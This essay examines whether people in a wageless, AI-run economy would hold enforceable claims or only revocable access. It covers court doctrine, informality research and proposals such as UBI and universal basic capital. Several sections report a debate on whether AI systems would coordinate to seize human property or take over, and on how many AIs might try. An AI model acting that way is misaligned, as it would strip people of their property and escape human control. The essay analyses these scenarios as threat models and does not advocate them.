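# Whether people would hold formal claims or only informal access in an AI-run economy

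## Formal claims and informal access: what the difference is

If AI systems did nearly all paid work, people could no longer live on wages and would have to rely on assets they own, payments they are legally owed, or goods and services that someone lets them use. A formal claim is a right to goods, money or assets that the holder can enforce by law. Informal access is use that lasts only as long as the provider or the authorities allow it. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether most people in such an economy would hold formal claims or have only informal access, and about how much a formal claim would be worth.

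### One household, five sources

Suppose a household of two adults and a child lives in an economy where people no longer earn wages. It owns some company shares and the house it lives in. An insurer pays it a private annuity, a fixed income for life that one of the adults bought while there were still jobs. The state sends a monthly payment under a statute that sets the amount and the conditions. An AI company lets the family use its service for free, for medical advice, the child's schooling and most of the paperwork.

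How firmly the household holds each of these depends on who can end it, whether they must give a reason, whether the holder can go to court, and whether the holder can sell it or pass it on. The answers below follow the general outline of American law and assume that the AI company's terms let it withdraw the service at will.

| Source | Who can end it? | Must they give a reason? | Can the holder go to court? | Can the holder sell it or pass it on? |
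|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares | The state; a buyer of the whole company | The state needs a public purpose and must compensate; a buyer must pay a price | Yes | Yes |
| House | The state; an unpaid lender or tax office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private annuity | Nobody at will, but the insurer can go bankrupt | The insurer must point to a term of the contract | Yes | Hard to sell; usually ends at death |
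| State payment | The agency, for one person; the legislature, for everyone | The agency must; the legislature need not | Against the agency, yes; against the legislature, seldom | No |
| Free AI service | The company, at any time | No | There is little to sue over | No |

These differ by degree, and no single cutoff divides them into two groups. The house and the shares are the strongest and the AI service is the weakest, but whether the annuity ranks above the state payment depends on the question. The insurer can't simply decide to stop the annuity, but the payments depend on its ability to pay. The state is less likely to become insolvent but more able to change or end its payment by choice.

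Even strong claims are not secure in every respect. Directors decide whether a company pays a dividend, and courts seldom overrule them, so a family living on dividends has a more secure claim to its shares than to its income. Almost no one except creditors and the tax office can take the family's house, but property tax is due in cash even if nobody living there earns a wage.

The right to sell or bequeath an asset also matters more once wages are gone. A family with that right can sell the asset before it fails or leave it to a child who will never earn a wage. A family can't sell or bequeath the state payment, however generous it is.

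### Entitlement and expectation

American courts distinguish between having a claim to a benefit and merely expecting to receive it, at least when the government is the provider. The distinction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). Wisconsin State University–Oshkosh had hired David Roth as an assistant professor for one academic year, then declined to rehire him and gave no reason. Roth sued, arguing among other things that the university owed him reasons and a hearing under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. The Court disagreed, five to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that to have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs more than "a unilateral expectation of it" and must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it".

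Such a claim has to rest on something outside the Constitution, such as a state law, a contract or a settled understanding. Stewart contrasted Roth with the welfare recipients in the earlier case *Goldberg v. Kelly*. A statute defined who was eligible for welfare, so the recipients had a right to a hearing where they could try to show that they qualified. Roth's appointment ended on June 30, 1969, and no rule or statute entitled him to anything after that date.

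Needing something does not give a person a formal claim to it. The trial judge had weighed Roth's interest in keeping his job against the university's interest in dropping him quickly, and had found Roth's heavier. The Supreme Court replied that whether due process applies at all depends on the nature of the interest, not its "weight". The household above may depend on its free AI service more than on anything else it has, but on this reasoning that dependence does not give it a claim to the service.

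Under Wisconsin's own rules, three teachers doing the same work could be at different points on the scale. After four years a teacher had tenure, and the university could discharge him only for cause and on written charges. A newer teacher dismissed mid-year could request a review, which the authorities were free to refuse. A newer teacher who was not rehired had no right to a reason, a review or an appeal.

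Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the majority had drawn the line in the wrong place. Losing a teaching post can do lasting damage to a career, and he would have treated non-renewal as seriously as the withdrawal of welfare or a driver's licence. The majority did leave a narrower route, in which a practice can become a claim if people follow it firmly enough. Roth pointed out that the university rehired most of its one-year teachers, but Stewart answered that the trial court had found no "common law" of re-employment strong enough to require a hearing.

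A hearing protects the household against an official who misapplies the rule, but does little if the legislature repeals it. The Fourteenth Amendment also binds only governments, not companies. If the state ran the household's AI service under a statute defining who qualified, the household could demand a hearing before losing it. If a private company ran the same service, the household would have only the terms of service and whatever consumer law adds to them.

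### Where "informal" comes from

The word "informal" entered economics through research on people for whom the labour market had few jobs. The anthropologist Keith Hart lived in a slum in Accra, the capital of Ghana, from 1965 to 1968. His *Informal Income Opportunities and Urban Employment in Ghana* (1973) describes migrants from the north of the country, many of them "surplus to the requirements of the urban labour market", who did whatever work they could find for erratic and generally low returns. Economists of the time tended to count such people as unemployed. Hart's idea spread so fast that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, applied it to Kenya in a 1972 report, before his article was published.

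Hart distinguished formal from informal income by its reliability. As Hart (2005) recalls in *Formal Bureaucracy and the Emergent Forms of the Informal Economy*, formal incomes were regular and calculable because the state's laws stood behind them, and those laws had limited reach in Ghana's economy. Most economists instead defined the distinction by size, treating the informal sector as small businesses with low productivity and low pay, so "informal" came to sound like a synonym for "poor", which was never the intended meaning. Hart found that nearly everyone in Accra tried to combine formal and informal income. He placed the "commanding heights" of the informal economy among corrupt public officials, who often owned the taxis and rented rooms that poorer people operated.

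The ILO's 2015 definition of informality, which the OECD uses, covers work and businesses that formal arrangements do not cover, or do not cover sufficiently, "in law or in practice". It leaves out illicit activities, whereas Hart's original category included theft and gambling along with market gardening and brewing. People Matters reports that, under standards labour statisticians adopted in 2023, employees of registered firms and even of public bodies can count as informal. Most of the world's workers were in informal employment in 2024, 57.8% according to the United Nations' *Decent work and employment*.

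Informal arrangements can also provide better than formal ones for people whose work nobody needs. CORE Econ's teaching text *Informality and the capitalist economy* explains why, building on a 1954 paper by the economist Arthur Lewis. A firm that maximises profit hires a worker only if that worker adds to its profits, but an uncle with a shop may take on a nephew who adds nothing and share the takings. When India locked down in the spring of 2020, many people who had lost their jobs went to work on farms, and the share of working men in agriculture rose from about 33% to 42% in a year. The people who moved to farms had no legal right to a place there, and families without a farm or shop had no such work or income to share.

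Hart's test differs from the one in this section in one respect. Hart cared whether income arrives regularly, while the four questions are about whether anyone can enforce a claim to it. A free AI service might run without a break for twenty years and still be informal access.

### Why automation raises the question

A wage does badly on the four questions. Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, and a worker can't sell a job or leave it to a child. Earned pay is a legal debt, but next year's pay is at best an expectation, as Roth discovered. People still build their lives on wages because employers need workers, and someone who loses one job can usually find another. The Court relied on this when it held that Roth had lost no liberty, because he remained "as free as before to seek another" job. If AI does the work, that freedom is worth nothing, and legal protection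 has to provide the security that demand for labour used to provide.

The labour share is workers' pay and benefits divided by the value of output, and the capital share is the part that goes to asset owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the labour share of US GDP at around 60% for over a century, but that stability now looks less certain. The official measure for businesses outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It had stood between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the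 third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which it is below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

Most of this decline came before any AI system could do much office work, so AI can't explain all of it. Economists disagree about how much is due to weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). But if AI did all the work, the labour share would fall to about zero and the capital share would rise to about 100%. Everyone would then live on income from capital, whether they owned it or someone else did.

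Work gives people leverage as well as money, because they can strike or change employers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for human labour also constrains governments. States have seized property and revoked rights before, but they still relied on people to keep them running. That left people some influence and limited how long a regime could fail to meet basic needs. Automation would remove that limit, and its slow removal is a large part of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

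### On paper and in practice

A thief took Hart's laptop at Waterloo Station in London. Nobody disputed that Hart owned it, but the station police offered only to stamp an insurance form. Hart uses the story to argue that property claims in general depend on the state. People feel that a watch is theirs because they bought it and wear it, and they notice that dependence only when a stranger demands the watch on a dark night.

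Claims can also be enforced without written documents. In another of Hart's examples, which is invented, a Maasai night-watchman comes home from Nairobi with a new watch, and a fellow warrior asks for it. He has to hand it over. Property in the village is secure because the warriors defend it together, and a man who insisted on his private title would weaken the group that protects everything else he has. Researchers on land and housing have measured how much a legal title adds to this kind of possession, and the history of public benefits offers a similar test for promises written into statutes.

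The household therefore needs to know, for each of its five sources, both whether it has a claim on paper and whether it can enforce that claim. The table above covers only claims on paper. Enforcement depends on judges, clerks and police officers, and on what those people want. Hart wrote in 2005 that any legal system "requires living persons to implement its rules". That may no longer be true in an economy where AI does nearly all the work, and the effect of a court order would then depend on the systems that carry it out and the people who control them.

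The main views differ over what would secure people's claims once human labour no longer does. One is that AI systems and their owners would keep respecting human property because they would rely on the same laws, so people could live on what they own. Another is that most people own too little for that, so governments would have to tax the output of AI and give everyone a legal right to an income or a stake. A third is that property and public payments would both erode because the people holding them would have lost the means to defend them. The last is that goods and services would become so cheap that permission to use them would be enough, and few people would miss having legal title.

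## Whether AI systems would respect human property

If AI systems followed property law, a family that owned a house and enough shares could live without wages. But the systems would by then be strong enough to seize both, so the family's security would depend on whether they did. Some writers think AI systems that owned property themselves would leave human property alone out of self-interest. Critics doubt that self-interest would lead AI systems to protect people who no longer produce anything.

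### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what kind of robots they would want, and most wanted stupid, short-lived ones that were easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson compared the choice to emigration. Someone forced to move abroad looks for a place where goods are cheap, their skills are well paid and thieves are rare, rather than seeking out a country of sickly people or consulting a survey of national values.

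Hanson wrote that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect other people's savings. Hanson thought robots might do so if a single body of law settled their disputes with each other and with humans. Human savings would then buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, recommends that humans and robots live mixed together under the same institutions, so that they form alliances that include both.

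A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that people would be far better off with an AI that wanted them to do well than with one that merely traded with them. Hanson grants that robots' values matter somewhat, but thinks a law that both sides accept matters more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it naive to count on every future AI loving humanity. He writes that if Peru wanted something from China, it would look for a deal with rewards and penalties rather than try to make each Chinese leader fall in love with it.

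### Assadi's argument

Hanson said little about why powerful robots would keep using one law for everybody. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay by a writer who at first found his claim unlikely, offers a reason that doesn't require anyone to be kind. It treats law as a pact in which everyone promises in advance to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who tries to recruit a majority to loot a minority therefore risks punishment long before the majority exists. If the looting succeeds, it sets a precedent, so the winners must worry that a later majority will loot them.

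Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, builds a fuller argument on the same idea. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Unlike the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also want AIs to have rights, he does not assume that AIs will want to hire people for anything. His reasoning goes as follows:

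1. AIs with a right to wages and property will accumulate a lot, and it is worth little to them if anyone stronger can take it.
2. Stripping one class of owners of everything frightens the others. They work and invest less, so even the robbers find less to buy.
3. Better AIs will eventually make each AI obsolete. It will then hold savings and produce nothing, just like the humans.
4. AIs therefore have a reason to protect the property even of people who do no work.

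Assadi does not think this depends on a human instinct for property. Hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or eventually murder one who refuses. Secure property came later, as a way for large numbers of strangers to coordinate, and he expects AIs to need it for the same purpose.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason they don't do this is that seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy everyone's trust in property.

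Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned him about this in episode 48. Filan thought Alaska was too easy a case, because Alaskans own guns and would be hard to fight, and because other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. A superhuman AI might not see itself as similar to an idle human.

Assadi answered by imagining humans as the least capable group, with the A, B and C AIs each more capable than the last and all doing useful work. Filan asked why the A AIs would mind if the stronger AIs robbed the humans. The economy would still need the A AIs, so the others could cut off only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that the A AIs won't always be useful. Once the B and C AIs do everything better, the A AIs will be living on savings, and a rule that allows robbing the useless will apply to them. They therefore have reason to resist the rule while they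 can still withhold their work.

Filan accepted that this follows if AI progress continues and new AIs replace old ones. The argument therefore depends on how many AIs expect to become obsolete, and on whether they can cause trouble before then.

### War communism as evidence

Assadi cites Soviet Russia to show that insecure property ruins an economy. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized grain from the peasants and suppressed private trade, a system later called war communism. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) reconstructs output for those years, and most of the figures Assadi gave on the podcast are consistent with its estimates.

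| | Assadi | Harrison and Markevich |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy or large-scale industry | Down 80% | Down 84% from 1913 to 1921, and 78% from 1917 |
| All industry | Down 80% | Down about 75% from its pre-war level |
| Farming | Grain harvest down 40% | All farm output down 55% from 1913 to 1921, and 44% from 1917 |
| Urban wages | Down by about two-thirds | Money wages down 96% in real terms, with workers living on barter and stocks |

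Russia was also fighting a civil war, which would have made it poorer under any policy. But Harrison, in *Russia's national income, war and revolution, 1913-1928*, doubts that the fighting fully explains the decline. The economy shrank fastest in 1918, but fighting was widespread only in 1919. Between 1917 and 1919, the area peasants sowed fell by a fifth in provinces with fighting, but it also fell by 12% in provinces without any. Harrison and Markevich think Bolshevik policy, including the confiscations, was probably the first cause of the disruption, though they say the subject still needs a definitive study.

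This supports Assadi's second step, at least where the victims are producers. Peasants had no reason to grow a surplus that the state would take for little or nothing. Taking everything from an idle shareholder doesn't reduce production in this way. The closer Russian parallel to a human living on dividends is the aristocratic landlord. Landlords' estates went mostly to local peasants, which gained the Bolsheviks some peasant loyalty. When the Bolsheviks gave up war communism in 1921, they brought back the market but didn't restore the landlords.

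Even so, the seizures spread much as Assadi would predict. After the estates were seized, the state took over the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry in June, and by November 1920 it was taking over workshops with one or two workers. Armed brigades soon requisitioned grain from the peasants who had divided up the landlords' fields. Those peasants would have been right to fear the precedent, but few of them could have acted on that fear.

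### The comparison with retirees

Retired people already live among workers who could outvote or overpower them, and they mostly keep their property. Patel uses them as a model for relations between humans and AIs. He says that roughly 20% of a six-figure American income goes to old people. Few earners would choose to give a fifth of their pay to a 70-year-old stranger, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving the country. He expects AIs to make the same calculation, unless the tax rate is something like 99%.

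Retirees receive both public transfers and income from their own savings, and the comparison is meant to cover both. For savings, it fits Assadi's argument almost too well, because nearly every worker expects to be old and so has a personal stake in a rule that protects the old. Workers also have parents, and retirees vote. Assadi does not want to rely much on the analogy, because people have special norms about the old. He wonders whether AIs might want to retire too, but Filan pointed out that anyone building an AI to work would prefer that it didn't.

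A commenter under Patel's post objected that it is hard to find a group that lost all its economic power but kept its political power, and cited the European aristocracy as one that lost both. If that is the usual pattern, humans could not rely for long on the votes that help protect retirees today.

### Where AIs could draw the line

The most capable AIs are the hardest case for Assadi, because they may have nobody above them to fear. Filan imagined an economy where AIs that will never be surpassed do 60% of the work, lesser AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought the lesser AIs would still protect the humans indirectly. If they saw the most capable AIs rob the humans, they would demand higher pay or stop working, which could cost the most capable AIs more than the humans' property is worth.

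Filan replied that the top AIs could also get rid of the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Americans who conquered Alaska, by contrast, could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi said that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs under threat could destroy the computers the top AIs wanted. Some simple, repetitive jobs also suit small, cheap models, so the top AIs might have to rebuild the lesser ones. Both men left open how hard computers would be to destroy.

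An AI is also at less risk if it can keep upgrading itself. Assadi asked why humans couldn't do the same. Filan thought it would be harder for them, because engineers can inspect an AI and design it for easy upgrades, while the human brain didn't evolve to be upgraded. Filan seems right. Upgrades would protect people's property only if they let people keep up with the AIs, or at least stay useful to them.

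A related problem is that a generation of AIs that knew it was the last would have nothing to fear from the precedent of seizing human property. The generation before it would expect to lose its savings anyway, so it would have less reason to hold back. Assadi replies that economies keep changing even after the science is finished, because tastes and institutions change, so no AI could be sure that it would stay useful.

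AIs might also draw the line between themselves and humans, regardless of what anyone produces. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats such a sharp boundary as the main danger, because it lets each AI expect the others to join in robbing humans and makes the robbery look like a special case that won't be repeated. The paper proposes blurring the boundary with many kinds of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and trade and friendship between them. Assadi adds that most natural divisions do not lead to war, and asks why coalitions should form along this one when they could be mixed.

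Human treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent for how AI systems might treat people. Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that a stronger species will do the same to them. Assadi answered that animals can't understand an offer or keep a bargain, and that most people have never considered how AIs might one day judge them. Some people have, and Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, though most are not.

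### AIs that need no general rule

Property rights let parties who can't fully trust each other make plans. AIs that could agree on everything directly wouldn't need property rights, and could divide up human property without endangering their own. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate that well. Even rational parties can fail to strike bargains when each has private information, or when neither can commit to its future actions. AIs might share their code to prove their intentions, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the networks themselves. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one side could hide a back door in it.

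If AIs could coordinate far better than we do, even if imperfectly, that might be enough to leave people out. Assadi responded with the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and might not after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Filan thought this showed that few differences in sophistication matter, not that none do. He counted language as one that does, and thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every ability that matters in this way. He suggested that AIs might be able to simulate one another accurately, and so know in advance who would keep a promise.

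The number of independent decision-makers also matters. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined would find it easier to organise a takeover than millions would. A million copies of one model, all reasoning alike, might behave more like one agent than a million.

Assadi concedes that if only one AI mattered and it could do everything it needed by itself, it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. At the end of 2025, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, at 5 to 10%. Whether one happens depends mainly on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, progress accelerates. He thought the recent figure for AI was about as likely as not to be above one, but expected it to fall in an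 explosion, when there would be no time to build more chips or collect much new data.

Filan described a risk that comes from having many AIs. Each might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of trying to seize human property, but once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. With a hundred AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police each other.

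### Settlers and Tasmanians

Filan also pointed to the many cases where technologically advanced societies met weaker ones and took what they had. Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often the winners took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The princes of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. But the Aztec royals and the Chinese were still useful to their conquerors. The Spanish found Mexico easier to run through a family that people already obeyed, and the Mongols could tax the Chinese only because the Chinese went on producing.

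Assadi himself raises the case he finds hardest, Tasmania. In his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Assadi is not a historian, and he says parts of this are disputed.

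Assadi sees two differences between that case and the future he expects. The gap in capability was enormous from the first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan replied that the gap between humans and AIs will presumably become that large too. Assadi answered that humans and AIs would by then have shared one system for a long time. His argument therefore requires AIs to join human property law while people are still useful, and to stay in it afterwards.

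The Cherokees are a harder test of that hope, because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted similar farming and government. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration forced them to move to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises, which worsened the wars that followed. He also argues that worries about AI concern what would be rational for an AI, not what a racist president would do.

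Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy may be the more useful warning. He wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which Assadi says might have needed about 10% of their land, and to give up the rest in a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi considers the policy economically rational but doesn't say it was just. An AI-run economy could treat human owners the same way, leaving each with valid title to a tenth of what they once owned.

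### Who keeps the register

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that economists' models usually assume secure property rights. In practice, he argues, owning something often means that a state or a company keeps a database record with the owner's name on it. That record is worth something only if the state can detect violations and has the force and the will to stop them. Colonial and totalitarian regimes have shown many times that private property depends on power.

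Assadi can accept all of this. In his scenario, AIs would enforce property rights because each has an interest in the system lasting. That deters open seizures, which other owners would notice. But whoever runs the register can also change a fee, a voting rule or the terms for dormant accounts, and each change may be too small to alarm anyone. For a family living on dividends, such changes may be a more realistic danger than outright seizure.

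Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, calls it "rather unwise" to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence indefinitely. He was answering an essay about inequality in which human investors end up owning galaxies. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky mocks the belief that human property rights are "inviolable laws of physics" and says one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that property has certainly not been a robust category through past changes of this size.

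Assadi's AIs, unlike the sea, have savings and rivals. He and Hanson claim that each AI would want the other AIs to respect title deeds, including its own. They don't claim that a superintelligence would respect deeds for their own sake. Yudkowsky is right if there is only one superintelligence, or several that act as one, and Assadi agrees with him on this. The dispute is mostly about how many independent AIs there will be and whether they will need a rule that also covers humans.

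Mowshowitz expects AIs to coordinate at some point to take human property while respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. Even with property rights for AIs, Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10%. Without them, he thinks it is perhaps twice as high.

### What an AI can own today

At present AI systems own nothing. In AXRP's episode *44* (2025), Salib says that by default they are legally the property of the people or companies that own or make them. He and Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations can. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the contract and property rights. Some American legislators want to rule this out. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would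 declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from owning property. Missouri's House Bill 1462, from the same year, has similar terms.

If AIs can't own anything, whatever they earn belongs to humans or to human-owned companies, and a family with shares in an AI company has a claim on its models. On paper, this is the best arrangement for human owners. But it also leaves AIs with no property to lose if the system collapses, and it makes the law distinguish sharply between humans and AIs. Mowshowitz adds that AIs without property would find it hard to operate and transact. Their owners would probably let them manage accounts and companies anyway, so AIs could control a great deal of wealth without owning it.

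If AIs can own property, humans will no longer own the AIs. Assadi compares this to the end of slavery, when slave owners kept their other property but could no longer own people. People could still hold land, data centres and shares in the companies that make AIs. Those shares would be worth less if the companies couldn't keep what their AIs earned, and Filan suspected that the proposal was a disguised pause on AI development, because few companies would pay to train a worker that could keep its wages. Assadi replied that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or that the law could give the maker a partial stake. Filan then asked why anyone who could train such obedient AIs would need property rights for protection. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs may drift away from the values of the first. He also expects AIs to end up with most property without any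 theft, through higher earnings and investment.

Assadi would not give property rights to models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, because he thinks an AI should first have goals that persist from one situation to the next. But his argument also depends on a long period in which AIs own property while people are still useful. If bans like the one proposed in Ohio lasted until AI did nearly all the work, that period would never occur, and AIs would have no savings to protect when they decided what to do about people's.

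## The case for relying on public transfers

Even if AI systems respected every property right, most people would still be poor, because they own so little. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Many writers on AI therefore expect the state to tax whoever owns the machines and support everyone else, and some think it could do so indefinitely.

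### Five ways to share the income

Phil Trammell and Anson Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that earns the income. Both work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They use "AGI" to mean AI, including robots, that can do essentially all the work people do.

Philanthropy gives people the least control, since robot owners choose whether to hand over income. Under a universal basic income (UBI), the state pays everyone cash, and people influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote at shareholder meetings and keep collecting dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives the shares, votes and dividends to individuals. People would have the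 most control if each person also owned some machinery, with a device to redirect it, shut it down or destroy it, which Trammell and Ho call a kill switch.

The table puts these schemes through the four questions from the first section, again assuming American law and a typical version of each.

| Scheme | Who can end it? | Must they give a reason? | Can the holder go to court? | Can the holder sell it or pass it on? |
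|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor, at any time | No | Only over a binding pledge | No |
| UBI | The agency, for one person; the legislature, for everyone | The agency must; the legislature need not | Against the agency, yes; against the legislature, seldom | No |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The legislature, or the fund's managers if they set the payout | Usually not | Only if a statute promises each person a payment | No |
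| UBC | The state; a buyer of the whole company | The state needs a public purpose and must compensate; a buyer must pay a price | Yes | Yes, unless the grant forbids it |
| UBC with a kill switch | The state, if the owner doesn't switch the machine off first | The state needs a public purpose and must compensate | Yes, and the owner can also act without a court | Depends on the grant |

A sovereign wealth fund ranks above a UBI on Trammell and Ho's scale, but it may give each individual a weaker claim. A UBI statute would create an entitlement like the one in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, with a right to a hearing. A sovereign wealth fund belongs to the state. Alaska's pays cash to residents and Norway's pays for public services, but a Norwegian can't sue for a share of the fund.

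Philanthropy does worst on every question, and the sums given so far are small. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and share rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The ratio may rise, since a foundation can't easily spend shares in a private company, but nobody outside the foundation can require it to give more.

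The kill switch is the only item on the scale that doesn't depend on a court. Trammell and Ho compare it to a strike, in which workers withhold their labour. They admit that it may sound cartoonish and that fitting critical infrastructure with a means of destruction carries immense risks. As with a strike, acting alone would achieve little, because one family turning off one machine would have almost no effect.

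People could also take a cash payment and buy shares themselves, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should choose for them. Some people would save too little, perhaps because they grew up able to rely on earning a wage and to trust the state. A large fund may also invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small owners. Trammell and Ho also argue that if self-replicating drones let the richest owners turn wealth directly into force, everyone is safer when nobody owns too much. They liken this to the American Founders' argument for widespread gun ownership.

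Either kind of scheme might restrict what people do with their claim. The state might forbid people to borrow against future universal basic income payments, as it already does with Social Security, or to sell shares they receive as universal basic capital. Such rules keep people from ending up with nothing, but a ban on selling also stops a family from getting out of a company that is about to fail.

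### Paying people whose work earns little

Public payments already go to people with little to offer in return, which is the best evidence that they can last. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, and they argue that no law of nature rules out supporting the unproductive forever. They are responding to the worry that a UBI rests on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state keeps supporting citizens whose labour has become comparatively worthless.

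Proponents also explain how public transfers could work without much kindness from the rich. Suppose a rich man cheats on his taxes. Other rich people's taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay, and they keep paying because the same system would penalize them if they stopped. Taxpayers therefore enforce the arrangement on one another, and recipients don't have to.

This shows how a tax can survive, but not why the money would go to the poor. The same courts and inspectors could collect a tax that the rich spent entirely on themselves. Trammell and Ho come close to conceding this when they imagine robot owners who cooperate only with those who make an annual gift to the rest of the population. In principle such a custom could last forever without any law, but a shock could break it or the wealthy could renegotiate it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A UBI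 is safer because a legislature has to repeal it in public, although that helps only if the public can do something about it.

The weakness of the comparison with the elderly, as noted in the previous section, is that workers expect to grow old and retirees vote. The disabled are a somewhat better test, because most taxpayers don't expect to become disabled, though any of them might. The closest match to people in an AI-run economy is probably healthy adults without jobs, and rich countries treat them much less generously. In the United States, a working-age adult with no disability and no young child can generally get food stamps for only three months in any three years unless they work or train.

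That could mean that support depends more on votes and people's fear for their own future than on need. It could also mean that taxpayers refuse to support people they think could support themselves. If AI did all the work, nobody could support themselves by working, so the usual reason for refusing would no longer apply. The second reading seems at least as plausible, since the law uses work requirements to decide who qualifies for support. It gives some reason to expect that a society would treat the unemployed better if everyone were unemployed.

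### A share or a gift

In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), the anthropologist James Ferguson writes about southern Africa, where many healthy adults already had no prospect of a job. Mass unemployment had persisted there for decades while states expanded cash grants. Roughly three in ten South Africans received a grant when he wrote. The grants went mainly to pensioners, disabled people and those caring for children, so a healthy man of 30 without work usually got nothing of his own.

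Ferguson's title comes from the proverb that it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him a fish. He argues that if the fishing industry already has all the workers it needs, a man who learns to fish will still be unemployed. The man lacks a claim on the catch, which Ferguson calls a "rightful share". This share differs from a wage because nobody has to work for it, and from a gift because the recipient owes no thanks and doesn't have to prove that he deserves it. On this view, everyone living in a country has inherited part of its wealth, which comes from its land and minerals and from the labour and suffering of earlier generations.

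Ferguson draws partly on hunter-gatherers, among whom people who did not hunt can demand meat from those who did. He takes this custom to show that people can treat a share as a right without first treating it as a reward for work. Assadi cites the same custom for a different point, that secure property came later.

The idea applies easily to AI, because companies trained their models on other people's writing. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource.

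Mowshowitz objects that transfers to people without leverage are charity. If the recipients can neither threaten the payers nor withhold anything they want, the payments last only as long as the payers feel like making them.

One reply is that the law treats public transfers differently from private gifts. A donor can stop giving at any time, but a taxpayer who stops paying faces a penalty, and a recipient can sue an agency that withholds an entitlement. Ferguson would add that people will resist losing a payment sooner, and with less embarrassment, if they think of it as their property rather than as a favour.

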